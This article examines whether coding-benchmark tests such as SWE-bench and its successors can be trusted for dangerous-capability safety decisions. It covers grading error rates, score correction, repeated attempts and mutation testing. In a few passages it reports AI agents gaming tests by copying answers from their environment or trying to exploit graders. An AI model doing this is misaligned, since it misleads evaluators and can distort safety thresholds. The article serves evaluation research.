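# Can the tests in coding benchmarks be trusted when AI models are evaluated for dangerous capabilities?

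## What coding benchmarks measure and why safety decisions rest on them

A coding benchmark is a fixed set of programming tasks used to compare AI models. Each task has a *test suite*, the set of automated checks that determines whether a submitted program counts as correct. A model's score is the share of tasks on which its program passes. AI developers publish these scores when they release a model. Some also use them to help judge whether the model could do severe harm, especially by breaking into computer systems or automating AI research. How well a score can support that judgement depends a good deal on the *grader*, meaning everything that turns a submission into a score: the tests, the software that runs them and any human or AI judge.

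### One task from start to finish

Much of the research on this question concerns the benchmark SWE-bench and its successors. *SWE-bench* (Jimenez, Yang and colleagues, 2023) took its tasks from the history of real software projects on GitHub, a website where programmers store and discuss shared code. One task comes from Astropy, a Python library for astronomers. A user had filed a complaint (called an *issue* on GitHub) about the part of Astropy that reads QDP files, a plain-text data format. QDP commands can be in capitals or small letters, but Astropy recognised them only in capitals, so a file with the line `read serr 1 2` produced an error.

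The model receives the text of the issue and the project's code as it was before the fix. It must return a *patch*, a set of changes to that code. The model cannot see the tests while it works, so they are called *hidden tests*.

Claude 2, an Anthropic model from 2023, found the pattern that recognises commands and changed it from upper case to lower case. The new pattern matches lower-case commands but no longer matches upper-case ones. The human programmer had instead made Astropy ignore case in the whole pattern and in the word "NO", which marks a missing value in QDP data. This human fix is the *reference solution*, the one that the benchmark's creators consider correct. In SWE-bench it is also called the *gold patch*.

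To grade a patch, the benchmark's software restores the project to its old state, installs it, adds the test files that the human programmer submitted with the fix, applies the model's patch and runs the tests. It then checks the results for two lists of tests. *Fail-to-pass* tests fail on the old code and pass after the human fix, so they check whether the issue is gone. *Pass-to-pass* tests, which programmers call regression tests, pass both before and after the human fix, so they check whether the patch has broken something else. The Astropy task has one fail-to-pass test and eight pass-to-pass tests. Claude 2's patch failed the fail-to-pass test and also broke existing behaviour.

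A task counts as solved only if every test on both lists passes, and a test missing from the output counts as a failure. The headline score treats all unsolved tasks alike, whether the patch nearly worked or made things worse. Jimenez and colleagues sorted the failures in a separate analysis, in which they gave each model the files that needed editing. Of 1,078 Claude 2 patches, 110 solved the task, 26 fixed the issue but broke something else, 471 fixed nothing and broke nothing, 436 fixed nothing and broke something, and the remaining 35 passed some of the fail-to-pass tests.

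### What a pass establishes

Passing a finite set of tests does not prove a program correct, because each test checks the program's outcome only on a chosen input. A function that takes two 64-bit integers has 2^128 possible inputs, and the tests don't show how it behaves on the untested ones. Programmers accept this limit because they also read each other's code, but SWE-bench grades code by tests alone. The median task has 51 regression tests, but in 60% of tasks only one fail-to-pass test checks whether the issue is fixed. Jimenez and colleagues cautioned that running tests is not enough to guarantee that model-written code is reliable.

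Their method of checking the tests had a related limit. They ran each suite on the old code and again with the reference solution in place, and kept the task if at least one test went from fail to pass. This confirms that the tests can distinguish those two programs, but not that they would reject a wrong fix that resembles the right one or accept a right fix that looks nothing like the reference.

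Tests can reject correct fixes that look different from the original because the programmer who wrote them usually had one particular fix in mind and wanted to confirm that it worked. For that purpose, it does no harm to check the exact wording of a warning or call a new function by the name the programmer has just given it. But anyone else who solves the same problem will probably choose other words and names. Jimenez and colleagues anticipated part of this problem and removed tasks whose tests call functions or classes that first appear in the reference solution, but the broader problem remained. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* (July 2026) says that contributors write such tests to validate one specific change, often after long exchanges with a project's maintainers, so the tests, the merged code and the problem description do not always match.

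The Astropy task has a small gap of this kind. The user wrote only about commands, but the reference solution also covers the missing-value marker. If the hidden test contains that marker in lowercase, a patch that does exactly what the user asked will fail, and the model cannot find this out in advance.

### Wrong passes, wrong failures and gaming

A *false acceptance*, which papers often call a false positive, is an incorrect solution that the grader marks correct. Suppose the Astropy tests contained only files written entirely in capitals or entirely in lowercase. A patch that recognised `READ SERR` and `read serr` but not `Read Serr` would pass, although QDP treats all three the same. Real cases can be less clear. On a task from Requests, a Python library for web traffic, a model that Jimenez and colleagues had trained passed every test with a one-line change. They still called the model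 "lucky" because the human fix used the project's own conversion function, which handles cases that the model's line may not.

A *false rejection*, or false negative, is a correct solution that the grader marks incorrect. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) gives an example from scikit-learn, a machine-learning library. A user had reported that a function ignored its `copy` setting. The hidden test passes only if the code warns that the setting is being phased out, in the exact words the maintainers chose in a discussion the model never sees. A patch that made the setting work would therefore fail.

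*Gaming the test*, also known as reward hacking, means getting credit in a way that does not require the ability the evaluators want to measure. *Intern-S2-Preview* (2026), a technical report on an AI model for scientific work, describes changes made to the official environment of the coding benchmark SWE-Bench Pro to keep the correct answers out of reach of agents (models that work through many steps with tools such as a command line). If an agent copies an answer it finds in its environment, the grader correctly accepts the code, but the score is worthless as a measure of skill, so gaming is not just a kind of false acceptance. Other shortcuts exploit the grader itself and can earn credit for code that does not do the job. Attempts are not especially rare. On *SWE-Marathon* (2026), a benchmark of 20 very long tasks in software engineering and neighbouring fields, agents tried to exploit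 the environment or the checking software, successfully or not, in 13.8% of runs.

### SWE-bench and its two successors

Jimenez and colleagues released SWE-bench in 2023. They collected about 90,000 pull requests (proposed changes that a project's maintainers review) from 12 popular Python projects and kept the merged ones that resolved an issue and changed the project's test files. After they ran the tests with and without the reference solution, 2,294 tasks remained. The best model in their main experiment, Claude 2, solved 1.96% of them.

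OpenAI released SWE-bench Verified in August 2024, with help from the original team. It hired 93 Python developers to review 1,699 of the original benchmark's tasks, with three reviewing each task, and discarded any task that any reviewer found seriously flawed. That removed 68.3% of the sample, and OpenAI drew the final 500 tasks from the remainder. The best result for its model GPT-4o rose from 16% on the original benchmark to 33.2% on the new one. Easier tasks may explain some of the rise, but scores also rose among tasks of similar difficulty, which would be expected if the review had removed tasks that no model could pass.

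Reviewers rated how badly the tests might reject valid solutions. They could report the opposite error, accepting invalid solutions, only in a free-text field for other major problems, which gave easily gamed tests as one example. The "Verified" label therefore reflects a much stronger check for false rejection than for false acceptance. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified in February 2026. Its *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) attributes the decision to tests that still rejected correct solutions and to models that had seen answers during training.

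*SWE-Bench Pro* (Deng, Da and colleagues, 2025) presents a benchmark designed to be harder than SWE-bench and less exposed to training data. Of its 1,865 tasks from 41 projects, 731 are public, 276 come from the private code of startups, and the team holds back the other 858 to check later whether developers have tuned their models to the public ones. The average reference solution changes 107 lines across 4.1 files, against 33 lines and 1.7 files in SWE-bench. The team also tried to make the task descriptions match the tests. People consulted the tests while listing the requirements for each task and, where it mattered, named the functions and classes that the tests call. Reviewers dropped tests that were irrelevant to the description or too broad. Most of this effort, again, was aimed at preventing the tests from rejecting correct solutions. OpenAI recommended the public set as a replacement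 for SWE-bench Verified but withdrew the recommendation in July 2026, after estimating that about 30% of the tasks were broken.

### Ruling a capability in, and ruling it out

A *dangerous-capability evaluation* tests whether a model can do something that could cause severe harm, such as attacking computer systems. Developers use it to decide whether to release a model and how heavily to guard it. They need good evidence to rule a capability in, meaning that the model can do the harmful thing, or to rule it out, meaning that the model cannot do it even with proper tools and a determined user. Developers often don't have enough evidence for either conclusion.

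For some years, safety decisions rested mainly on ruling out dangerous capabilities. Early in 2025, Lawrence Chan of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, observed in Transformer's *The way we evaluate AI model safety might be about to break* that AI companies implicitly relied on low benchmark scores to justify safety. Safety researchers call this an *inability argument*. It is attractive because if a model cannot do the easy version of a task, nobody has to work out what it would do with the hard one.

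A high score is harder to interpret than a low one. A 2024 post on Planned Obsolescence, a blog about the future of AI, illustrates this with biological weapons. A model that answers hard virology questions may be useless when a laboratory procedure goes wrong, and one that can correct the procedure may still be unable to teach a novice. Failing at any of these stages suggests that the model is safe, but passing leaves experts arguing about whether it is dangerous. The post proposed agreeing in advance on a test hard enough that passing it would justify costly action. One example was a randomised trial in which non-experts try to make a relatively harmless virus, half with an AI mentor and half with only the internet.

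A high score on SWE-bench shows that a model can repair Python libraries, but further argument is needed to show that it could break into a well-defended network or run a research project. A low score is less conclusive than it looks. It may reflect the *scaffold*, the software that feeds information to the model and carries out its actions. OpenAI pointed out in 2024 that GPT-4 scored anywhere from 2.7% to 28.3% on a 300-task subset of SWE-bench, depending on the scaffold. The grader may also have rejected correct work, which makes the model look weaker than it is and weakens the case for ruling a capability out. Scores can also be too high, because graders accept incorrect work or models game the tests, and this weakens the case for concluding that a model has a capability.

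### Coding results in developers' safety policies

The large AI developers have policies that link a model's safeguards to what it can do: OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework. OpenAI's case is easy to trace because the company has publicly explained how one coding benchmark bears on its policy.

In 2024, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework had a risk category for model autonomy. The ability to complete software engineering tasks unaided was a key component of the category's Medium level, and OpenAI used SWE-bench as one of several evaluations for that level. It built SWE-bench Verified out of concern that a faulty benchmark would lead it to underestimate or overestimate the risk.

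OpenAI announced a revised policy in April 2025 in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025). The revised *Preparedness Framework* tracks several areas, including cybersecurity and AI self-improvement. For each area, OpenAI describes how severe harm could occur and sets *capability thresholds*, the levels of ability that require stronger safeguards. It commits not to deploy a model that is past a threshold until safeguards have sufficiently reduced the risk. According to AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a model reaches the High level in self-improvement when its impact equals that of giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career research engineer as an assistant, compared with how those researchers worked in 2024. Reaching that level triggers security controls. Counting solved GitHub issues does not directly measure this kind of impact. AI Lab Watch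 also noted that the framework does not discuss the details of OpenAI's evaluations, so OpenAI seems to rely largely on its own judgement to decide whether a set of scores means that a model has reached a threshold.

Even so, OpenAI wrote in its audit of SWE-Bench Pro that benchmark results inform its deployment and safety decisions. It added that flawed evaluations can misrepresent a safety case, the structured argument that a system is safe enough to use.

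OpenAI used the evidence in both ways in the summer of 2026. On 7 August it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that internal evaluations of its forthcoming model Astra indicated significant advances in coding and cybersecurity. Based on these results and expert assessments, it could not rule out cyber capabilities at the Critical level, which lies above High. OpenAI could therefore no longer rely on an inability argument, but it had not yet established that Astra had the capability. After further evaluations, it stated in *Path to Astra* on 1 September that Astra meets the Critical threshold. This means that, given suitable tools and access, the model can discover previously unknown security holes in a wide range of well-defended systems and work out how to exploit them without step-by-step human direction. Because the August conclusion drew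 on internal evaluations, it is evidence that coding ability feeds into a threshold decision, but not that a SWE-bench score did.

The thresholds may soon change. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported on 18 August that OpenAI is rewriting the Preparedness Framework, most of which dates from 2023, now that its models are approaching or reaching the framework's critical levels.

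## How grading errors change a measured capability

Capability thresholds are defined by what a model can do, but benchmarks estimate this by counting the solutions a grader accepts. How far the score is from the model's true capability depends on how often the grader accepts wrong solutions, how often it rejects correct ones, and how good the model is.

### From the true share to the score

Suppose a model truly solves a share t of the tasks. The grader accepts correct solutions at rate a and incorrect ones at rate f, so a perfect grader would have a = 1 and f = 0. Correct solutions then add a·t to the score, and incorrect ones add f·(1 − t). The observed pass rate p is the sum:

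p = a·t + f·(1 − t)

In an invented example, a grader accepts 80% of correct solutions (a = 0.80) and 10% of incorrect ones (f = 0.10). On a benchmark of 1,000 tasks, a model that truly solves 10% produces 100 correct solutions and 900 incorrect ones. The grader accepts 80 of the correct solutions and 90 of the incorrect ones, so the model scores 17%, and more than half of its passes are false. A model that truly solves 90% gets 720 passes for correct solutions and 10 for incorrect ones, so it scores 73%.

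| True share solved | Points from correct solutions | Points from incorrect solutions | Observed score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 10 | 10% |
| 10% | 8 | 9 | 17% |
| 33.3% | 26.7 | 6.7 | 33.3% |
| 90% | 72 | 1 | 73% |
| 100% | 80 | 0 | 80% |

The two errors cancel when the grader wrongly accepts as many solutions as it wrongly rejects. This happens when the true solve rate t equals f/(1 − a + f), which is one third here. The score is too high when t is below that value and too low when t is above it. If a developer set a threshold at a score of 75%, a model would have to solve about 93% of the tasks to reach it, so the model that solves 90% would fall short.

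So the same tests can overstate weak models and understate strong ones. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) derives the same relation for AI models that grade other models' answers. In its example, a judge accepts 30% of wrong answers and rejects 10% of right ones. These errors cancel out when a model's true accuracy is 75%, so the judge overstates the accuracy of every model below that level.

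### Recovering the true share

Anyone who knows a and f can run the calculation backwards:

t = (p − f)/(a − f)

This correction comes from epidemiology. Rogan and Gladen (1978), in *Estimating prevalence from the results of a screening test*, showed that the share of people who test positive for a disease is a bad estimate of the share who have it, and showed how to correct it. In medical terms, a is the test's sensitivity and 1 − f is its specificity.

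*The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* (Edwards, Zivich and colleagues, 2026) applies the estimator to a health survey in East Africa. Of 225 pregnant participants who took a rapid HIV test, 12 (5.3%) tested positive. With a sensitivity of 94.1% and a specificity of 96.9%, both from a separate validation study, the corrected figure is 2.4%. But the specificity comes from only 32 people without HIV, one of whom tested positive, and the corrected figure has a standard error of 3.7 percentage points. The correction removes a bias, but the resulting estimate is too uncertain to be of much use.

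The formula fails when a = f, because a grader that passes right and wrong answers equally often gives no information about the model. When a is only slightly above f, small errors in the inputs cause large errors in the result. The formula can also give impossible answers, below 0 or above 1, if the assumed error rates could not have produced the observed score. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) reports such answers for an AI judge that checked whether recommended items were in a catalogue. For one catalogue, the specificity was estimated from three labelled examples, and three of the four corrected values were below zero. In *Catching One in Five* (2026), an AI judge flagged no defects in a batch of conversations where human reviewers confirmed 23, and the correction could not recover any of them.

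More often, the obstacle is that nobody knows a and f for the benchmark in question. To estimate them, someone must check solutions for correctness without relying on the tests, and those solutions must resemble the ones in the evaluation. Lee and colleagues calculate that, for the judge in their example and an observed score of 30%, a confidence interval narrower than ten points requires about 200 hand-labelled answers, even if the number of graded answers is unlimited. For SWE-bench, an expert would have to study a patch to unfamiliar software to produce each label.

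### What repeated attempts do

Evaluators who want to know what a determined attacker could get out of a model have reason to allow several attempts at each task and count it as solved if any attempt passes. But each extra attempt is another chance for the grader to accept a wrong answer. If the grader accepts each wrong answer with probability f, and its errors are independent, the chance that it accepts at least one of k wrong answers is 1 − (1 − f)^k. With f at 10% and ten attempts per task, a model that could not solve any of the tasks would score about 65%.

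Grading errors on repeated attempts at the same task are correlated, because a gap in the task's tests is still there on the next attempt. In the extreme case, the tests for one task in ten accept every wrong answer and all the other tests accept none. The average f is still 10%, but the incapable model now scores 10% after ten attempts, the same as after one. Real benchmarks lie somewhere between this case and fully independent errors.

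*Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) shows how large this effect can be for correct answers to mathematics problems. Llama-3-8B-Instruct had an average success rate of 27% per attempt across the problems. If all the problems were equally hard for it, it would solve 96% of them at least once in ten attempts. The measured figure was 61%, because the model almost never solved 44 of the 128 problems. An evaluator who put an average false-acceptance rate into the formula for independent errors would similarly overestimate how many problems have at least one false acceptance over repeated attempts.

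Errors are also correlated across models. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that when two models both get a question wrong, they often give the same wrong answer, and that this is more common among accurate models. Tests that miss one model's mistake will therefore tend to miss other models' mistakes too. Adding more AI judges also helps little if they tend to miss the same errors. In Iyengar's data, a third of the 11,015 wrong answers to a set of mathematics questions were accepted by at least six of eight judges.

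In *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) had models attempt each exercise in HumanEval, a set of short Python exercises, until an answer passed the original tests. They then checked that answer against HumanEval+, which has many more tests for the same exercises. False acceptances became more common as the number of attempts grew, because the models passed the easy exercises within a few attempts, and wrong answers were more likely to pass the original tests on the hard exercises that remained.

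The researchers also assigned a value of 1 to each accepted correct answer and a penalty to each accepted wrong one. When the penalty was four times that value, the best number of attempts was five or fewer for all four models they examined, even if computing was free. That result applies to a user who can judge answers only by the tests. An attacker can usually see whether a break-in worked, so false acceptances distort the evaluator's estimate more than they hinder the attacker.

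Giving a model more attempts does little to reduce false rejections when the task itself causes them. For example, the scikit-learn test that requires the exact wording of a warning the model was never shown will probably reject the tenth correct patch for the same reason as the first.

One partial remedy is to count a task as solved only if at least two attempts pass, as *Visualizing Distribution Coverage in Generative Diffusion Models* (2026) does for image generators. If each of the incapable model's attempts has an independent 10% chance of wrongly passing, this lowers its score after ten attempts from 65% to 26%. It doesn't help when a task's tests accept the same mistake every time.

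### Three error rates that reports confuse

The term "false-positive rate" can mean f, the share of wrong attempts that the grader accepts. Some papers use it for the share of accepted answers that are wrong, which is f·(1 − t)/p. The two rates can differ widely. In the invented example, f is 10% for both models, but 53% of the weak model's accepted answers are wrong, compared with 1.4% of the strong model's.

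*Precise Debugging Benchmark* (2026) checked 216 patches that had passed a benchmark's tests but differed from the reference solution. It submitted them to the official grader of LeetCode, a website of programming exercises, and the grader rejected four. The paper reports this as a "false-positive rate" of 1.85%, which is the share of these accepted patches that were wrong. That doesn't determine f, the share of wrong patches that the tests accept, because f also depends on how many wrong patches the tests rejected. If they had rejected 20 others, f would be 4 out of 24, or 17%. If they had rejected 396, it would be 1%.

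Other reports count faulty tasks. *Large Language Monkeys* (2024) found that 11.3% of the problems in SWE-bench Lite, the 300-task subset of SWE-bench, had tests that could give different results for the same solution and sometimes failed even the reference solution. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of SWE-Bench Pro tasks were broken. Neither figure can be subtracted from a score, because a faulty test can still give the right verdict on a model's patch, and a wrong verdict can raise or lower the score.

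These distinctions help explain how two seemingly conflicting findings can both be true. Stroebl and colleagues found that the accepted answers of weaker models are more often wrong. Iyengar, who also used HumanEval+ to decide which answers were correct, found that the original tests accepted 1.5% of the wrong answers from Vicuna-7B, a weak model, and 31% of those from the much stronger GPT-4o. Across 17 models, this rate rose almost perfectly in step with ability. Iyengar presents this as a replication of the earlier result, but the two studies measure different things and found opposite trends. A strong model makes fewer mistakes, so few of its accepted answers are wrong, but its mistakes are probably subtler and harder for simple tests to catch.

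Some of the rise may come from HumanEval+. Stroebl and colleagues point out that the exercises are often ambiguous about unusual inputs. A strong model makes so few real mistakes that disputed answers could make up much of what HumanEval+ marks wrong. Still, the gap between 1.5% and 31% is a good reason not to apply an f measured on last year's model to this year's. Iyengar likewise concludes that the grader's error rates need to be measured again whenever the model changes.

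### Whether shared errors leave rankings intact

A natural objection is that all models face the same tests, so the errors should cancel when one model is compared with another. If a and f really are the same for models A and B, the difference between their scores is

p(A) − p(B) = (a − f)·(t(A) − t(B))

As long as a is greater than f, the better model still scores higher, apart from chance, but its lead shrinks. With the invented figures, a true lead of ten points appears as seven.

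*Visualizing Distribution Coverage in Generative Diffusion Models* supports the objection, arguing that after many attempts, model rankings are far more robust than absolute scores because the same evaluator grades every model. But it measured false acceptances by pairing images with unrelated prompts, so its error rate depends only on the evaluator. In coding benchmarks, the error rate also depends on the programs being graded, since some wrong programs are much more likely than others to pass the tests.

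*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows that two models can be ranked in the wrong order when error rates differ between them. Two AI judges graded the answers that Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B gave to biology questions. Gemma was truly 4.8 percentage points more accurate, but the raw verdicts of one judge, Mistral Large, put it 12.7 points behind. The standard correction, which used one set of error rates for both models, put it 33 points behind. For this judge, a − f was about 0.38 on Qwen's answers and only 0.09 on Gemma's. A different method, which used hand-labelled answers from each model, correctly put Gemma ahead but overestimated its lead at 14.9 points.

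Fiedler studied AI judges, and test suites may well be more consistent. But the HumanEval figures show that test suites can also have very different error rates for different models. In those figures, the stronger models had the higher f, which would tend to widen their lead rather than reverse it. Closer grading has still changed the rankings of coding agents, as when *SWE-ABS* (2026) strengthened the tests. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) cites a finding that 24% of the top 50 positions on the SWE-bench Verified leaderboard were incorrect. When agents' scores are close together, a few wrong verdicts are enough to reorder them.

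So the objection holds for large gaps but is weak for small ones. It is also of limited use for safety decisions. A ranking helps if a developer has already shown that an older model is well below a threshold and the new one is clearly weaker. But the worrying case is usually a new model that is stronger than all the others, and a ranking doesn't show whether that model has reached the threshold.

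### Which error threatens which claim

An inability argument needs an upper limit on t. False acceptances can only have raised the score, so evaluators who make this argument can ignore them and set f to zero, which gives

t ≤ p/a

A low score shows that a model has low capability only if the grader rejects few correct solutions. If a model scores 17% and the grader accepts at least 80% of correct solutions, the model solves at most 21% of the tasks. If the grader might accept only 30% of correct solutions, the true figure could be as high as 57%.

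A claim that a model has crossed a threshold needs a lower limit. Here evaluators can ignore false rejections, which only lower the score, and set a to 1:

t ≥ (p − f)/(1 − f)

If a model scores 73% and f, the share of incorrect solutions that pass the tests, is at most 10%, the model solves at least 70% of the tasks. If f could be as high as 50%, that minimum drops to 46%. A model that exploits the grader to get credit for incorrect work also raises f.

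This suggests where to focus an audit. The reviews of SWE-bench Verified and SWE-Bench Pro emphasize false rejection, which is useful for an argument that a model lacks a dangerous capability but much less useful for a claim that it has reached a threshold. Evidence about false acceptance becomes more important as models improve and developers can no longer rule out a dangerous capability, as OpenAI found with Astra.

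A developer who wrongly concludes that a model is incapable may release it with weak safeguards, while one who wrongly concludes that it is dangerous loses time and money and withholds a useful product. When the possible harm is severe, missing a capability is normally the worse mistake, which is a reason to set the alarm at a score below the capability level. With a = 0.80 and f = 0.10, a model that truly solves 75% of the tasks is expected to score 62.5%, so a developer concerned about the 75% level should act at 62.5%. If the error rates are uncertain, the alarm should be set lower still, though this will cause more false alarms.

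### Whether the score reflects the intended ability

Even a perfect correction gives only the share of tasks solved, which may not reflect the ability an evaluator cares about. In measurement theory, this is a question of *construct validity*. Zhu and colleagues divide the problem into two parts. A benchmark has *outcome validity* when a pass means that the agent completed the task, and a and f describe this part. It has *task validity* when an agent can complete the task if and only if it has the ability in question.

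One clear example is τ-bench, where agents handle customer requests such as changes to airline bookings. Some requests are deliberately impossible, such as changing a non-refundable ticket, and the agent is supposed to recognise this and refuse. An agent that returned an empty response to every request passed 38% of the tasks, more than an agent built on GPT-4o. A developer can easily find this kind of flaw by running an agent that does nothing and checking that it scores zero.

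Copied answers are also a failure of task validity, and the Rogan-Gladen correction cannot remove them from a score. Low scores can mislead too. In WebArena, a benchmark of tasks on websites, limits on requests to the sites stopped agents from completing tasks. Zhu and colleagues examined ten widely used agent benchmarks and found that seven had flaws in outcome validity and seven had flaws in task validity.

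A benchmark can pass both checks and still be a poor measure of danger. In *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and warned about chains of proxies, in which a measurement stands in for one thing, which in turn stands in for another. For example, halving a model's score for toxic language does not necessarily halve the harm that language causes. In a coding benchmark, the error rates a and f cover only the first step of the chain, from passing the tests to a correct patch. The later steps run from a correct patch to general programming skill, then to the ability to break into a defended system, and finally to severe harm.

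Yu and colleagues also found that 79% of the 210 benchmarks relied mainly or entirely on the share of outcomes in one of two categories, such as harmful or harmless, and that only 36 distinguished degrees of harm. Coding scores have a similar limitation because they usually give every task equal weight. A model that scores 17% may have solved the easiest tasks or the few that resemble a real attack, and the implications for safety would be very different. The later steps of the chain need other evidence, such as randomised trials with human participants.

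## Measuring a test suite by planting faults

To find out how often a grader accepts wrong solutions, an evaluator needs solutions known to be wrong. Labelling real submissions by hand is slow, so software engineers often create wrong solutions by putting a fault into a correct program. They then run the tests and check whether any fail. This is called *mutation testing*, and each faulty variant is a *mutant*.

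### How it works

Suppose a function checks whether someone is old enough to vote. It takes an age n in whole years and returns yes if `n >= 18`. The test suite has two tests: age 10 must give no, and age 30 must give yes.

A mutation tool copies the program, changes one thing in the copy, runs the whole suite on it and records whether any test fails. If one does, the suite has rejected the mutant, or "killed" it in programmers' language. If every test passes, the mutant has survived. The tool then returns to the original program and makes a different change, so each mutant contains a single alteration. Four mutants of the voting function give these answers:

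| Program | Age 10 | Age 30 | Age 18 |
|---|---|---|---|
| `n >= 18` (original) | no | yes | yes |
| `n <= 18` | yes | no | yes |
| `n == 18` | no | no | yes |
| `n > 18` | no | yes | no |
| `n > 17` | no | yes | yes |

The two tests catch `n <= 18` and `n == 18`. They miss `n > 18`, which would turn away every 18-year-old, because no test uses age 18, the only age at which it differs from the original. The programmer can see from this undetected fault that the suite needs a test for age 18.

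The last mutant, `n > 17`, survives for a different reason. No whole number lies between 17 and 18, so the mutant gives the same answer as the original for every age. Programmers call this an *equivalent mutant*. It is not a fault, so a suite should not lose marks for accepting it.

The *mutation score* is the number of rejected mutants divided by the number of mutants that are faulty. If a tool makes 20 mutants, 2 are equivalent to the original and the tests reject 12, the score is 12/(20 − 2) = 67%. The tests wrongly accept the other six, so the false-acceptance rate f is 33% for this set of mutants. It may be quite different for the wrong solutions that AI models submit.

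Published scores also depend on which mutants the researchers count. *Oracles That Cannot Fail* (2026) reports one score as 26.09% when mutants in code that no test runs count as survivors, and as 41.38% when they are left out. Neither convention is wrong, but readers comparing scores from two papers need to know which one each paper used.

### Running a line and checking its result

A more common measure of a test suite is *coverage*, the share of the program's code that runs during testing. Coverage is easy to compute, but it does not show whether any test checked the result. A test that calls the voting function without checking its answer still adds to coverage, but it would reject only mutants that crash or never finish.

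Trail of Bits' *Use mutation testing to find the bugs your tests don't catch* gives an example in which the tests check the answer and still miss a fault. A function accepts deposits of at least 1 ether, a digital currency. One test deposits 2 ether, another deposits a tiny fraction of 1, and together they run every line. If a programmer accidentally raises the minimum to 2 ether, both tests still pass. The firm, which audits software for security flaws, also describes a real audit in which its engineers disabled a line of code and the project's tests still passed. When they looked into why, they found a flaw that could have let attackers drain funds. A firm that sells audits will naturally choose a success story, but the deposit example is enough to show that tests can run every line and still miss a fault.

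Better evidence comes from ordinary software. Just, Jalali and colleagues (2014), in *Are Mutants a Valid Substitute for Real Faults in Software Testing?*, collected 357 bugs that developers had found and fixed in five Java programs. They built 480 pairs of test suites that differed by a single test, so that one suite missed the bug and the other caught it. In 258 of the pairs, the test that caught the bug did not increase coverage, because the older tests had already run the faulty code without detecting the bug.

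### The two assumptions behind it

A mutation tool typically makes one small change, while real mistakes can be large and complex. *Hints on Test Data Selection* (DeMillo, Lipton and Sayward, 1978) uses two assumptions to justify small changes.

One assumption is that programmers' errors are small, which later writers call the competent programmer hypothesis. *Theoretical and Empirical Studies on Using Program Mutation*, by Budd, DeMillo and colleagues, assumes that if a competent programmer who understands the task well writes an incorrect program, it is still close to a correct one. The other assumption, the *coupling effect*, is that tests that catch simple faults will often catch complex ones too. A test for age 18, for example, would probably also expose a program that mishandled both the age limit and the voter's citizenship.

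Both assumptions were about people, and they fit some model-written patches better than others. Claude 2's patch for Astropy, which swapped one letter case for the other, is the kind of near miss that a mutation tool might produce. But many model-written patches, including most of Claude 2's on SWE-bench, are far from correct.

This matters less than it might seem, because tests usually catch a solution that is far from correct. The wrong solutions that pass tend to be near misses, which mutants imitate. Iyengar's results suggest that stronger models make subtler mistakes, in which case near misses will matter more as models improve.

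### Whether mutants stand in for real faults

Andrews (2005) compared automatically generated mutants with known faults in several programs and concluded that the two were similar. Faults that people had planted by hand seemed harder to detect than real ones. A test suite measured against deliberately difficult mutants can therefore look worse than it would on real faults.

Just and colleagues tested the idea on a much larger scale, with 230,000 mutants. For each real bug, they checked whether the test that exposed it also helped reject mutants. It did for 73% of the bugs. Another 10% would have required new or stronger kinds of mutation, and the remaining 17% had no counterpart among the mutants. The share of mutants a test suite rejected correlated with its detection of real bugs more strongly than coverage did.

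Papadakis, Shin and colleagues (2018) objected in *Are Mutation Scores Correlated with Real Fault Detection?* that this comparison had not controlled for the size of the test suites. A suite with more tests will reject more mutants and catch more real bugs, so the two numbers would rise together even if mutants were no guide to real faults. When Papadakis and colleagues compared suites of the same size, in both C and Java programs, the correlation became weak. Fewer than 1% of the mutants behaved like the real faults, and the rest mostly added noise to the score.

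The same study found that suites with the highest mutation scores caught significantly more real faults than randomly chosen suites of the same size. Two earlier studies that Papadakis and colleagues review also found that the benefit appears mainly at high scores. So it is worth trying to reject the surviving mutants, even though the difference between two middling scores may mean little.

For a coding benchmark, this makes the list of survivors more reliable than the percentage of planted faults caught. Each non-equivalent survivor is a specific wrong program that the tests accept, and it should have failed whether or not it resembles a real fault. Treating the percentage as 1 − f for an AI model's submissions is much riskier.

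### Why equivalent mutants are hard to recognise

A person can see that `n > 17` and `n >= 18` give the same result for every whole number, but no automatic procedure can correctly decide whether two programs are equivalent in every case. This follows from Alan Turing's 1936 proof that no general method can tell whether an arbitrary program will ever finish.

No procedure can always recognise equivalent mutants. Suppose a function returns 0 for every whole number x, and a mutant of it runs some other program Q for x steps, then returns 1 if Q has finished and 0 if it has not. If Q never finishes, the mutant always returns 0 and is equivalent to the original. If Q finishes after a million steps, the mutant returns 1 from x = 1,000,000 onwards. A procedure that always recognised equivalent mutants could therefore tell whether any program Q ever finishes, which Turing showed to be impossible.

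It is often easy to tell whether a mutant is equivalent, but the hard cases leave an unknown number of equivalent mutants among the survivors. Kiele, Saad and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Rule-Based Mutation Testing*, cite estimates that 5–20% of mutants are equivalent. *Boosting LLMs for Mutation Generation* (2026) treats the share as negligible in practice and leaves equivalent mutants in the calculation. If the true share were 20%, a perfect test suite would score only 80% by that method. Conversely, a reviewer who mistakes a subtle fault for an equivalent mutant makes the tests look better than they are.

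### Faults written by language models

Traditional tools create mutants by fixed rules, such as replacing `>=` with `>` or `+` with `-`. This takes little compute, but many of the mutants don't run, behave like the original or fail the simplest test. Language models can instead write mistakes that make sense in context, such as forgetting a case in the task description. *Test vs Mutant* (2026) cites a benchmark evaluation in which model-written mutants improved fault detection by nearly 30% over the best rule-based approach.

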